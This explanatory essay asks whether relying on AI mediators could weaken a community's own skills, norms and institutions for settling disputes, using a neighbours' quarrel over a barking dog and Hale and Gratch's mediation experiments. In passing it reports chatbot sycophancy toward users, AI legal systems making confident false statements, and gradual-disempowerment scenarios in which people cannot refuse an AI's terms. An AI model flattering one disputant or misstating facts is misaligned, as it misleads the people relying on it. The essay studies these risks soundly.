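# Does AI mediation weaken a community's ability to settle its own disputes?

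## What it means to hand disputes to AI, and what might be lost

AI mediation is the use of an AI system to do some or all of a mediator's work between people in dispute. A mediator is a third party who helps the disputants reach their own agreement and has no power to impose one. Less formal uses matter too, such as when people ask a chatbot who is right in a quarrel or have it write their messages to the other side. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can do all of this at any hour and at little cost. If a community settles its quarrels this way for years, and the service then fails or disappears, can its members still settle disputes themselves? *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) includes a version of this worry in a list of skills that AI may damage, namely that people who turn to AI instead of their peers get less practice in negotiating and disagreeing.

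### A quarrel about a dog

Suppose Ruth lives next door to Daniel, whose dog barks in the yard most nights. The problem is ordinary enough that *Complaining about your neighbour*, a guide from the English advice charity Citizens Advice, specifically covers barking dogs.

This is not yet a dispute. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) describe three steps that lead to one. Ruth must first see the barking as an injury (naming), where before she put her bad sleep down to age. She must then hold Daniel responsible and think that something could be done (blaming). Finally, she must tell him so and ask for a remedy (claiming). A dispute begins when Daniel rejects the claim in whole or in part, which includes stalling or offering a compromise. Most troubles never become disputes, because people do not notice the harm or only complain to a friend.

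Ruth and Daniel can negotiate by talking to each other and looking for terms both will accept. If that fails, they can bring in a mediator. In many towns this would be community mediation, which is free or cheap help with local disputes, usually from trained volunteers. Or they can go to arbitration, in which a third party hears both sides and makes a binding decision.

A facilitative mediator only helps the parties talk, while an evaluative mediator also proposes terms and says what they are worth. The distinction comes from law professor Leonard Riskin's grid of mediating styles in *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (1996). *Exploring Helpful Tensions between Divorce Mediators and Clients* ranks the grid as the most influential of several such schemes for training and practice. Wolters Kluwer's *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual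 Framework* calls the two models misleading and counts Riskin among their critics. The distinction is still useful here as a rough scale, because a system that proposes terms takes over more of the disputants' work than one that only helps them talk.

People were using software to resolve disputes long before they used chatbots. Santa Clara University (2026) defines online dispute resolution (ODR) as the use of information and communications technology to help parties resolve their disputes. ODR can work with or without AI, and with or without a human mediator or arbitrator. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, date it to the mid-1990s, when strangers began trading over the internet and neither courts nor ordinary mediators were practical for small claims between distant parties. eBay built an early system for its buyers and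 sellers. Courts and tribunals later adopted ODR for small claims, traffic cases, evictions and family matters. The field calls the technology the "fourth party", which either supports or replaces the human third party.

### Four degrees of hand-over

The lightest use of AI in a dispute is to advise one side. Ruth types out what has happened and asks whether she is being unreasonable. The reply rests on her account alone, and language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Advice can change a quarrel before the other side hears anything about it. Felstiner and colleagues describe a disputant who, after talking to a lawyer, becomes convinced that what had looked like the opponent's mistake was done in bad faith. Neither the lawyer nor the opponent need know that the disputant's view has changed. A chatbot could do the same to Ruth, or it could calm her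 down. Either way, she has handed over some of the work of judging whether the matter is worth raising and how it looks to her neighbour.

At the second degree, AI drafts the messages. Ruth writes a furious paragraph and the software returns a civil one. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe an experimental platform, LLMediator, that rewrites inflammatory messages in this way. Ruth still decides what she wants, but she no longer has to cool down first or find the words for it. If Daniel uses the same tool, they could settle the matter without exchanging a sentence that either of them wrote.

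At the third, AI mediates between them. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, built such a mediator for a staged quarrel between an online buyer and seller. After each message, a small language model rates the need to step in from one to ten, and any score above seven triggers a larger model to write a message. The instructions list the reasons to step in: personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstanding, a demand the other side cannot meet, or a direct request for help. They also require the model to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. Ruth and Daniel could still say no, but the system would take over much of the work of calming things down and searching for a trade.

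At the last degree, Ruth and Daniel each submit an account, and AI issues a ruling that binds them. Existing services mostly stop short of this. The American Arbitration Association and its international division offer an "AI Arbitrator" which, as Mondaq describes it, assesses claims and drafts awards for a human arbitrator. The association says it trained the model on more than 1,500 real construction awards. In February 2026 the tool served only construction disputes argued on documents, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026), so it did not cover disputes like Ruth and Daniel's.

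Handing more of a dispute to AI does not necessarily give people less practice at resolving disputes. A neighbour in an AI-mediated chat still has to answer the other side, while one who only takes advice from an AI may never speak to the other side.

### Skills, norms and institutions

Three different things could weaken, and each would show up in a different measurement.

Dispute skills are a person's abilities in a conflict to listen, state a claim, take the other side's view, trade, apologise and mediate for others. The test is how well people do once AI help is gone. Hale and Gratch use a scoring method that would work for this. Each party divides 100 points among the issues according to how much they care about each one. A party's score is the sum, over all issues, of *w* × *ℓ*, where *w* is the points placed on an issue and *ℓ* is how fully that party got their way on it, from 0 to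 1. Walking away scores zero.

Suppose Ruth puts 80 points on quiet nights and 20 on keeping her complaint on file with the landlord, while Daniel puts 30 on leaving the dog outside and 70 on getting the complaint withdrawn. If the dog comes in every other night and the complaint stays, Ruth scores 60 and Daniel 15, a joint total of 75. If the dog comes in every night and Ruth withdraws the complaint, she scores 80 and he scores 70, a joint total of 150. Skilled negotiators find the second deal. A loss of skill would mean that, without AI, the same people reached such deals less often than they used to, or walked away without a deal more often. The score omits other outcomes, such as whether the two neighbours stay on civil terms. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) counts interpersonal skills among those that are inherently hard to quantify.

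Dispute norms are a group's shared expectations about how people raise and settle quarrels and enforce the settlements. For example, neighbours may expect each other to knock on the door before writing to the landlord, or to treat an apology as the end of the matter. Such norms depend on what onlookers will think. The anthropologist Jane Collier, whom Felstiner and colleagues quote, observed that in agrarian societies such as Spain nobody could safely overlook an apparent insult, since others would then treat that person as having no honour. To measure a norm, a researcher could ask residents separately what a decent neighbour does first and see whether the answers agree, then check how many informal promises people keep when nobody enforces them. If the norm were being lost, residents would give different answers and break more promises. If everyone agreed that a decent neighbour opens the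 mediation app first, the norm would have changed rather than vanished, but it would be of little use if the app stopped working.

Dispute institutions are the lasting bodies, roles and procedures through which a community settles conflicts, such as a mediation centre, a tenants' committee or a retired caretaker whom everybody trusts. The measures are straightforward: how many mediators are active, how many cases they hear, who pays, and how long Ruth would wait for a meeting. These institutions could collapse even if every resident could still settle a quarrel.

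Counting disputes would not show whether AI mediation weakens a community's ability to settle them. A drop in recorded disputes could mean that neighbours get on better, or that they have stopped raising grievances. AI could also increase the number by helping people name injuries they used to put up with, and some of those claims would be justified. Felstiner and colleagues took seriously the possibility that too little conflict surfaces.

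### Ways of coming to depend on a machine

Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of practice. Someone who has talked her way out of a dozen quarrels may be worse at it after ten years of letting software do it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, explains that each act of delegation may be reasonable and efficient, but together they can wear the skill away. It treats deskilling as the most visible of the harms it discusses and, in principle, the simplest to address, because there is an earlier level of performance to compare against and the remedy is to resume practice.

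Ruth's grandson, by contrast, has put his quarrels to a chatbot since he was twelve. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work from the start. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, stresses that such a learner can look fluent as long as the AI is there. The grandson has no earlier level of skill to be compared with and no old habit to revive. This is probably more serious for a community than Ruth's case, because it grows with each generation. Quinn also describes mis-skilling, in which people adopt the machine's errors as their own way of reasoning. A boy whose chatbot always took his side might come to believe that the other person is usually at fault.

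Automation complacency is a separate problem. It means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Ruth accepts proposed terms without reading them and discovers on Saturday night that they keep the dog indoors only "on weekdays". She may negotiate as well as ever, and the harm occurs while the system is running, not during an outage.

Losing the ability to settle disputes is different from preferring to use AI. Ruth may be able to knock on Daniel's door and sort the matter out, but like the app better. Usage figures can't show which has happened, because in both cases the person keeps using the app. Researchers encountered this problem long ago when studying the "narcotic effect" in labour arbitration, where using a third-party procedure makes the same parties more likely to need it next time. Finding out whether people have lost the ability requires testing them without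 the AI.

A preference for AI mediation can still weaken a community's ability to settle disputes, in two ways. First, *SCAN* (2026), a framework for dividing tasks between people and generative AI, describes how someone who keeps delegating a task they could do stops practising it, and the skill may erode. Second, the community can lose its institutions. If everyone in the street prefers the app, the volunteer mediators get no cases and leave, and the mediation centre closes even though nobody has lost any skill.

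### How mediation fails

Dependence on AI mediation matters mainly because all mediation sometimes fails, most obviously when the parties stop negotiating without an agreement, which is called an impasse. In a staged dispute that Hale and Gratch print, a human mediator suggests a refund in return for the goods, and the seller agrees at once. The two parties then argue over a bad review and an apology, the seller says he does not negotiate with customers like this, and the buyer walks away. Hale and Gratch took the scenario from a collection of unmediated dialogues, about one in five of which ended in impasse.

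An AI mediator may also be biased or wrong. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy report both faults in AI systems doing legal work, including false statements made with high certainty. Professional bodies have responded with rules for practitioners. Guidance that UMass Amherst (2026) announced in April calls for consistent human oversight and warns of bias, weak data security and lack of transparency. The American Arbitration Association tells mediators and arbitrators to preserve their own judgment and avoid overreliance on the technology. Neighbours who use AI without a practitioner must oversee it themselves, which requires the same dispute-settling skills that relying on AI might weaken.

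Daniel may also refuse to take part, either because he does not want software in his private affairs or because he distrusts a tool that Ruth chose. Solicitors Journal's *AI and online mediation reshape civil justice* explains that English courts can now order parties into alternative dispute resolution, which includes mediation and other ways of settling a dispute without a trial. But few people would go to court over a dog, and people ordered to take part can still refuse to agree.

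Finally, the service may stop because of an outage, a price rise, a new law or a company's decision to drop the product. An impasse, error or refusal affects one quarrel at a time, and neighbours can cope if someone nearby knows what to do. If the service stops, every household that relies on it loses it on the same day, and any remaining human mediators would face all the quarrels at once.

### The study that would answer the question

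An ideal study would measure skills, norms and institutions in dozens of similar communities, perhaps housing estates, and then randomly assign some of them to receive AI mediation. Researchers would follow all of them for years, long enough for children to grow up with the service, and would ask about grievances people never voiced as well as open disputes. They would then switch the AI off everywhere for some months and watch how people handled both real and staged quarrels. If residents did as well as before but returned to the AI when it came back, their preference would have changed. If they did worse than they once had, they would have lost a skill. If young people did worse than their peers on the comparison estates, that would point to never-skilling, meaning that they had not learned the skill in the first place.

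The nearest published design, proposed in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026), would follow clinicians over time and test them at intervals with the AI off, because good performance with AI can hide poorer performance once it is withdrawn. A similar study of neighbours would be harder to run, since residents of the comparison estates would already have chatbots on their phones, which nobody could easily take away.

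No known study has followed a community in this way. Even for work in general, the field evidence that people become less capable of working without AI is thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists one contested observational study in medicine, a pattern from aviation and some small or correlational findings, but also a large body of results from earlier technologies that points the other way. The evidence on disputes is therefore indirect and comes from short experiments, other kinds of automation, the records of human arbitrators and online platforms, and the history of community mediation.

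## The argument that a community could lose the ability to settle its own disputes

Since nobody has run that study, the worry starts out as an argument. It has five premises:

1. People keep their dispute skills only by practising them.
2. AI mediation reduces how much they practise.
3. Nothing else makes up for the lost practice.
4. AI mediation will sometimes fail, perhaps for everyone at once.
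5. When it fails, people will need their old skills, norms and institutions sooner than they can rebuild them.

If all five premises hold, a community that has relied on AI for years will one day have to settle its disputes without it and will be unable to. The argument needs every premise, so someone who thought each one 80% likely, and independent of the others, would put the chance that all five are true at about one in three. The premises can also hold to different degrees, and a slight loss of practice followed by a short outage would not be a problem.

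### Practice, and how much of it AI takes away

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, argue that such abilities need exercise. They wrote the paper for DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen residents study a public question and recommend an answer. They call the abilities people use there "muscles", because a muscle weakens without use and grows with training.

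This argument largely assumes that people lose the ability to settle disputes when they stop using it. But people who have not ridden a bicycle for twenty years can still ride one, and apologising may be more like cycling than like playing the violin, which gets worse without practice. Practice also doesn't always improve a skill. A man can shout at his neighbours for thirty years without getting better at settling disputes. If Ruth and Daniel settle for a deal worth 75 points between them, nobody tells them that they missed one worth 150. People may need practice with feedback, and everyday quarrels supply little of it. If so, a community loses little when AI takes those quarrels over.

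AI mediation doesn't necessarily reduce practice, even if it does part of the work. Many grievances go unraised, and free mediation could lead people to raise more of them. The amount of practice neighbours get is roughly the number of grievances they raise multiplied by the share of the work they still do themselves. Suppose they have 100 grievances a year, raise 20 of them and do all the talking, which gives them 20 units of practice. If a free AI mediator leaves them half the work but leads them to raise 60 grievances, they get 30 units. If they raise 60 but do only a fifth of the work, they get 12.

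Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, make a similar case about public debate. Citizens' assemblies typically seat 50 to 200 people because facilitators, venues and payments cost money, whereas software can summarise, translate and moderate for one more participant at very little cost. Their condition is that AI must support people's own reasoning and not do it for them. This condition matters more for a community's skills than how many people take part, because an AI that attracts 60 quarrels and does all the work of settling them gives nobody any practice.

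AI mediation could also raise the average amount of practice people get in handling disputes while leaving the community's best peacemakers with none. A shy tenant who would never have knocked on Daniel's door gets her first experience of making a claim, but the retired caretaker who used to settle six quarrels a year no longer settles any.

### Tools that strengthen a skill and tools that replace it

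The obvious reply to the third premise is that people learn from a good mediator. Ruth hears the mediator restate Daniel's complaint fairly, sees Daniel calm down, and tries it herself next time. An AI mediator could teach her at least as patiently as a volunteer and explain each step if she asked.

Whether AI mediation would weaken a community's ability to settle its own disputes depends on its design. Chwalisz and colleagues borrow a test from the complexity scientist David Krakauer, which is to take a tool away and see what people can still do. Someone who has trained on an abacus can do arithmetic without it, so the abacus is "complementary". A tool is "competitive" if the ability fades once the tool is gone. They apply this distinction to seven abilities, which they call "muscles".

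| Muscle | What it involves | AI use that replaces it | AI use that strengthens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Examining one's own values and beliefs | Inferring a person's position from demographic data | Asking people to state their values and notice tensions between them |
| Reasoning | Weighing evidence and expertise | Presenting ready-made conclusions | Turning dense briefings into podcasts or videos |
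| Dialogue | Listening, answering, giving reasons | Drafting a person's contribution | Translating speech live |
| Vulnerability | Sharing feelings, tolerating conflict | Softening harsh language | Pointing out an objection the group has passed over |
| Collaboration | Moving from separate views to a shared judgement | Handing the group a finished summary of what it thinks | Offering a rough summary for the group to revise |
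| Imagination | Picturing other arrangements | Supplying the possible futures | Finding precedents, or answering with questions |
| Facilitation | Guiding a discussion and building others' ability to do so | Deciding who speaks and when | Giving a novice facilitator private hints |

The list suits an assembly better than a dispute between neighbours, but Ruth needs most of it to talk to Daniel about his dog, and facilitation is close to what a volunteer mediator does. It also helps to distinguish between uses of AI in a quarrel. If Ruth and Daniel share no language, translation software removes an obstacle and leaves them all the work that might teach them something, whereas software that rewrites her furious paragraph does some of that work for her. Chwalisz and colleagues accept that softening insults could stop a fight in a volatile online forum, but they think it may leave assembly members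 less able to tolerate friction.

Their table is based on reasoning rather than measurement. They say that many of these tools have never been put through Krakauer's test, so they have to judge the likely result for each one. Their evidence from practice is anecdotal. For example, some facilitators told them that groups lost energy when AI took over sorting their ideas into themes.

The argument also applies to human facilitators. On this view, a facilitator who does everything leaves the group no more able to run its own discussion, and the best facilitators gradually withdraw as the group learns. Replacing the AI with a human mediator would therefore not by itself protect a community's skills. Researchers have run trials to test whether mediation can teach these skills, but a community that learns them needs the mediator less, so a company paid per case has little reason to sell one that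 teaches well.

Lena Slachmuijlder, an adviser at the peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground, doubts that today's chatbots teach anything useful about conflict. In an essay that the Kroc Institute published in February 2026, she argues that they offer care but need nothing in return. Because they do not interrupt or ask the user to change, she says, someone who confides in one for years gets used to a relationship without friction and loses the capacity to handle conflict with people. This is a good argument about AI as a confidant, but it applies less well to AI mediation, where Daniel is still there and still wants his dog outside. Slachmuijlder also gives a reason to doubt the third premise, because she names two tools that make people practise. Discurso.ai simulates negotiations and gives feedback, and Sway takes students through structured conversations on controversial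 topics. However, people who can have AI smooth over their quarrels may not choose to practise.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's Cyber Ambassador, compares letting software deliberate for people to sending robots to the gym to lift weights for them. The robots may lift a lot, but the people get no stronger. Tang was talking about the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements a divided group can accept. The comparison works for a citizens' assembly if one purpose of an assembly is to give citizens practice in deliberating. Ruth just wants to sleep, and people who only need a dispute settled are right to let software do the work.

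Some dispute skills, plausibly including writing a formal letter of complaint, may become safely obsolete. Chwalisz and colleagues concede that some skills can safely be lost, giving the example of the calculator, which competes with mental arithmetic but frees people for harder mathematics. A community cannot so easily spare the skills it would need to oversee the AI or to do without it, such as judging whether terms are fair, hearing out an angry person, or persuading a reluctant neighbour to talk.

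Wichers's argument in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* suggests that a community could also lose the ability to leave a disagreement open. She distinguishes tools that contribute to democratic conflict from tools that replace it, and puts the Habermas Machine in the second group because its designers treated agreement as the goal before anyone had spoken. In a local dispute, a mediator built to maximise settlements might similarly press Ruth to compromise on a claim she ought to win, or push two neighbours to resolve a difference they could have lived with.

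### Why a community can lose more than its members do

Suppose a quarrel between two neighbours in Ruth's street can be calmed if either of them, or any of three others who know them both, has the skill to do it. If each of the five has a 50% chance of having the skill, the chance that nobody has it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If AI mediation cuts each person's chance to 20%, that figure rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A 60% fall in each person's chance therefore makes it about ten times as likely that nobody can calm the quarrel. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that people lose the skill independently. If the whole street stopped practising because it used the same app, people would tend to lose the skill together, and the chance that nobody had it would probably be higher.

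By the same arithmetic, if each person's chance fell only from 50% to 40%, the street would be stuck just 8% of the time. A community with spare peacemakers can lose some of them without much harm, but for the same reason it might not notice the decline until late.

People also learn from one another, so one person's loss of skill can reduce what the next person learns. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a mathematical model of how this could happen to practical skills. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled of *N* people. Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good performers. If the spread of the curve is *β*, the best of *N* people will on average be *β* ln *N* above the group's mean. This gap grows with *N* because a larger group is more likely to contain someone outstanding.

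Copying then wastes some of that advantage. The most common result falls short of the expert's skill by an amount *α*, which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. A few learners do better than the expert through luck or experiment, and this long tail lifts the average result by 0.577*β*. Putting the gain and the loss together gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

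Δz̄ = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Average skill holds steady when the two sides cancel, which happens at *N*\* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). For a skill with *α*/*β* = 7, that is e^6.423, or about 616 people. Average skill rises by 0.49*β* per generation with 1,000 people to copy and falls by 0.72*β* with 300. The threshold rises steeply with difficulty, from about 83 people when *α*/*β* is 5 to about 4,550 when it is 9. A shrinking group can therefore keep or improve its simple skills while it loses its hard ones.

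Henrich designed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. At one Tasmanian site, people had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Then bone tools vanished. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 items in their toolkit, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. Henrich estimates that a Tasmanian learner could learn from about 800 people.

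Applying Henrich's model to mediators is an analogy. He was writing about spears and canoes, he assumes learners can tell who is best, and the values of *α* and *β* for calming an angry neighbour are unknown. The figure of 616 is therefore not a staffing target for a mediation centre. The mechanism might still carry over. For a would-be mediator, *N* is the number of people she can watch or question, and it would shrink if quarrels moved into private chats, even with peacemakers as skilled as before. Decline could also happen within a lifetime, because Henrich allows a step in the model to be a season instead of a generation. For volunteers, a step could be one intake of trainees. An AI mediator complicates this because it might be the best mediator in town and people could learn by copying it, but they would lose that example if the service stopped.

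Anthropologists and archaeologists disagree about whether population size matters as much as the model implies. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object that the result depends on everyone copying the best performer. If children copy only a parent, or everyone copies the most common behaviour, the link between population size and skill disappears. They also reject the Tasmanian story, arguing that bone points were easy to make and that Tasmanians went on making harder things, including woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. Of eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, only two found the predicted link.

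Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the theory does not require people always to copy the most skilled person. If people do so a fraction *p* of the time and otherwise copy a parent, *p* multiplies the right-hand side of the equation. Skill changes more slowly, but the threshold stays the same. Henrich and colleagues add that several of the negative studies measured total population size, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information.

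Even the number of mediators in a town may mislead, because a group's exposure to losing variety by chance is measured by its effective population size. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) calculates this as (*N* − 1)/*σ*² in a stable population, where *σ*² is the variance in how many learners each person influences. If a town's mediators all learned from one trainer, its effective size would be small however many mediators it had.

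The experiments conflict as well. Henrich and colleagues cite laboratory tasks in which being in a larger group helped people accumulate skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), successive groups built paper planes, and the smaller populations improved the most. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had earlier found support for the theory in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), which reported that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits across 40 farming and herding groups. Yet *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a tally in which more than two-thirds of the tests went against the population-size hypothesis.

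With a record like that, Henrich's threshold cannot support the argument about mediators. Vaesen and colleagues, who are among its critics, also note that people who lose their experts can practise more, and that a few specialists can sustain harder skills than a crowd of generalists. A town may be better off with ten busy mediators than with 600 occasional ones, as long as the ten still get cases.

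### Norms that depend on use

Besides skills, a community could lose its members' knowledge of what to expect from each other in a dispute. Ruth may know how to apologise but not whether Daniel will treat an apology as the end of the matter. She learns that from seeing how other quarrels ended.

The Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie made this argument about lawyers in "Conflicts as Property" (1977). He argued that conflicts are valuable and that professionals take them away from the people they belong to. He described a hearing in a Tanzanian village over a broken engagement, where the former couple sat at the centre, relatives and neighbours joined in, and the judges did very little. In a European court, by contrast, lawyers decide which facts are relevant and the parties barely speak. Christie thought that when lawyers take over, the community loses a chance to work out what its norms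 are, because ordinary people never get to argue about what should count as blame or as an excuse.

An AI mediator could take a conflict away from the parties, in Christie's sense, but it could also give one back to them. A neighbour who would have hired a lawyer might use it to speak for herself. However, it would not restore the roomful of villagers if it works through private messages.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight features that the lasting ones tended to share. One was that members had quick access to a cheap, local place to resolve conflicts. Even honest members needed this, because rules are ambiguous. For example, if each household must send one person to clean the canal, it may be unclear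 whether a nine-year-old counts.

AI mediation is quick and cheap, so it meets most of Ostrom's description and may serve a community better than a distant court, but it is less clearly "local". When irrigators settle the matter of the nine-year-old in front of each other, everyone learns what the rule now means. If two households settle it in an app instead, nobody else learns the outcome, and the next pair may settle it differently. A service could publish anonymised outcomes, but residents would then read what their norms are without taking part in making them.

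In *Order without Law* (1991), the law professor Robert Ellickson described how ranchers in Shasta County, California, settled disputes over stray cattle mostly through shared norms rather than formal institutions. The law on who paid for the damage differed between parts of the county, but Ellickson found that this hardly mattered. Ranchers believed that a good neighbour is responsible for his own animals, whatever the law says. They kept a rough mental account of favours and damage, and let small debts balance out over time. If someone would not cooperate, they complained, then gossiped, then threatened the animals, but they very rarely sued.

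This worked because the ranchers expected to deal with each other for years and because news of bad behaviour got around. Confidential AI mediation would make such news less likely to spread. If Daniel breaks three promises about his dog to three different neighbours, and each takes it up privately with the app, nobody learns that he is unreliable.

But Ellickson's ranchers are also evidence against the argument, because their norms survived even though they could have gone to court at any time. An outside forum therefore does not destroy norms just by existing. The ranchers' norms may have survived because lawsuits are slow, expensive and unfriendly, and an AI mediator is none of these. Researchers have tested in the laboratory whether outside enforcement weakens norms of cooperation.

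### When the service stops for everyone

Human mediators are sometimes unavailable too, but rarely all on the same day. If each of a town's 1,000 households relied on its own peacemaker, and each peacemaker were unavailable one day in a hundred, about ten households would be without one on a typical day, and they could ask a neighbor's for help. If all 1,000 relied on a single AI service that was unavailable just as often, nobody would lack help on most days, but everybody would on three or four days a year. The average number of households without help would be the same, but during an outage no neighbor would have a mediator to share.

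Chwalisz and colleagues raise this risk for citizens' assemblies. If assemblies come to depend on models from a few companies, a jump in prices or a geopolitical rupture could disrupt them all at once. Only an assembly culture that had kept deep human skills, rather than letting AI replace them, could carry on.

The natural objection is that such failures will be short or partial. A dispute about a barking dog can wait three days. If one company withdraws its service, people can switch to another, and a town could run an open model on its own computers. Chwalisz and colleagues recommend something close to this, pointing to public AI projects in Spain and Switzerland, though they expect such models to cost more and perform worse at first. The objection seems right about ordinary outages. The premise depends on a rarer event: a ban, a war, the discovery of a flaw that makes people distrust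 all such systems at once, or a price that poor neighbourhoods cannot pay. The worst case would be an event that both stopped the AI and caused more disputes, as an electricity shortage might.

### Getting the ability back

The harm from a long failure would depend on how fast people recover. Henrich describes a slow recovery in the Banks Islands in the Pacific, whose inhabitants lost the skill of making canoes. By the middle of the nineteenth century, people on the largest island had begun to relearn it, but their canoes were still too crude to travel beyond the local island group. In Henrich's model, gifted individuals may repeatedly reinvent a lost skill, but it dies out each time because there are too few people to sustain it.

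Unlike the islanders, a modern town can draw on books, recordings and people in other towns who still know how to mediate, and it can train a volunteer in weeks. A sudden need would also give everybody plenty of practice. So individual skills might come back fairly quickly, at least for those who once had them. Institutions would probably take longer, since a mediation centre has to find money and premises and earn a reputation for fairness. Norms might be the slowest to return, because each person waits to see what the others will do.

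Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn of a far larger loss in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human work and thought. As AI replaces people in all three, that need weakens, and humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system tries to seize power. They count conflict resolution among the "social technologies" that spread because they helped the communities that used them. Communities with harmful customs tended to fail in competition with others, which limited how bad customs could get.

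Applied to neighbours, the argument would be that residents of a street normally suffer when they hold grudges and break promises, which gives them a reason to behave better. If an AI mediator shields them from the consequences, bad norms can persist unnoticed until the service stops.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop developing a human skill because they expect AI to take it over. If this happened in mediation, volunteers would not sign up and councils would not fund training. A town could then lose its mediators before AI was good enough to replace them, and AI might never become good enough.

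They conclude that such a process could weaken the means by which societies normally correct their mistakes, and so become impossible to reverse. This is hard to believe of a single town, because help could come from outside. It becomes more plausible if every town makes the same change in the same decades. Even then, the scenario is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, whereas the argument about failure requires AI to stop working. A community could suffer from either, but not from both at once. If the AI never stopped working, the community's members would never lose their mediator in the middle of a dispute, but they would be unable to refuse its terms.

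A small version of that problem could arise without a catastrophe. A town that wanted to drop its AI mediator would first have to settle a dispute between residents who liked the service and those who feared depending on it. If the residents could no longer settle such disputes themselves, they would have to ask the AI to mediate.

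## Experiments with AI mediators and AI advice

The argument depends partly on how much of the work of settling a dispute AI takes over and whether people come away more or less willing to deal with each other. Researchers have studied both questions in experiments, some using AI as a mediator between two parties and others using it to advise one person.

### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch ran the most direct test, recruiting 164 people in the United States to play an online seller. In the scenario, a buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, thinks the wrong one arrived and wants a refund. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies. Sellers could nearly double their $3.50 fee by getting their way on the issues they had said they cared about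 most. They earned no bonus if either side walked away.

The buyer was always OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the sellers learned this only afterwards. Some sellers had an AI mediator built on the later GPT-5, some had a human mediator and some had none. The human mediators were 50 other recruits without training. They read the same short instructions as the AI and earned a bonus if the parties reached a good deal.

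Of 55 disputes with the AI mediator, 47.3% ended in impasse, compared with 58.0% of 50 with a human mediator and 54.2% of 59 with no mediator. These differences were not statistically significant (p = .53). If mediation had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about half the time. The groups were small, and a rough 95% interval for the difference between AI and human mediators runs from 30 percentage points fewer impasses with AI to 8 points more, so AI mediation might prevent many impasses or none.

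The AI did calm the sellers. GPT-4.1 rated the emotion in each message, and the average score for anger, fear and sadness combined fell from 0.24 just before an AI message to 0.18 just after it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Human mediators' messages made no significant difference to either. To check whether sellers would have calmed down without mediation, Hale and Gratch had a model mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in. Sellers' emotions did not change significantly at those points.

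GPT-4.1's emotion ratings are not very reliable, however. When people rated 50 of the sellers' messages, their ratings correlated moderately with GPT-4.1's for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for fear (0.03).

The effect of this calming on a person's skills is unclear. A seller who cools down because a third party spoke up has not practised controlling his own temper, but he has stayed in an argument he might otherwise have left and has had to answer the other side while still annoyed.

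### Who finds the trade

Hale and Gratch also tested whether AI helps people find deals that are better for both sides. They measured this with the joint total described earlier, whose maximum depends on how differently the two people rank the issues. Ruth put 80 points on quiet nights and 20 on the complaint to the landlord. If Daniel had divided his points the same way, every deal would be worth 100 points between them, because whatever one gained on an issue the other would lose. Since he put 30 on the dog and 70 on the complaint, they can reach 150 if Ruth gets her way on the dog and Daniel gets his on the complaint.

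To measure this room for trade, Hale and Gratch treat each person's points as a vector, a list of numbers that defines a direction, and compare the two directions:

IP = 1 − (**x** · **y**) / (|**x**| × |**y**|)

Integrative potential (IP) is 0 when two people divide their points in the same proportions and 1 when they care about entirely different things. For Ruth and Daniel, the top of the fraction is 80 × 30 + 20 × 70, or 3,800. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, 82.5 × 76.2, or about 6,280. The fraction is therefore about 0.6, and subtracting it from 1 gives an IP of about 0.4.

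When IP was high, disputants with the AI mediator tended to score more joint points than those with human mediators. The difference was marginal (p = .056, just above the usual .05 threshold). It is also hard to interpret because a walk-away counts as zero points, so a higher average can come from more agreements or better ones. The finding also depends on sellers with unusual priorities, since a seller with exactly average priorities would have had an IP of only about 0.08.

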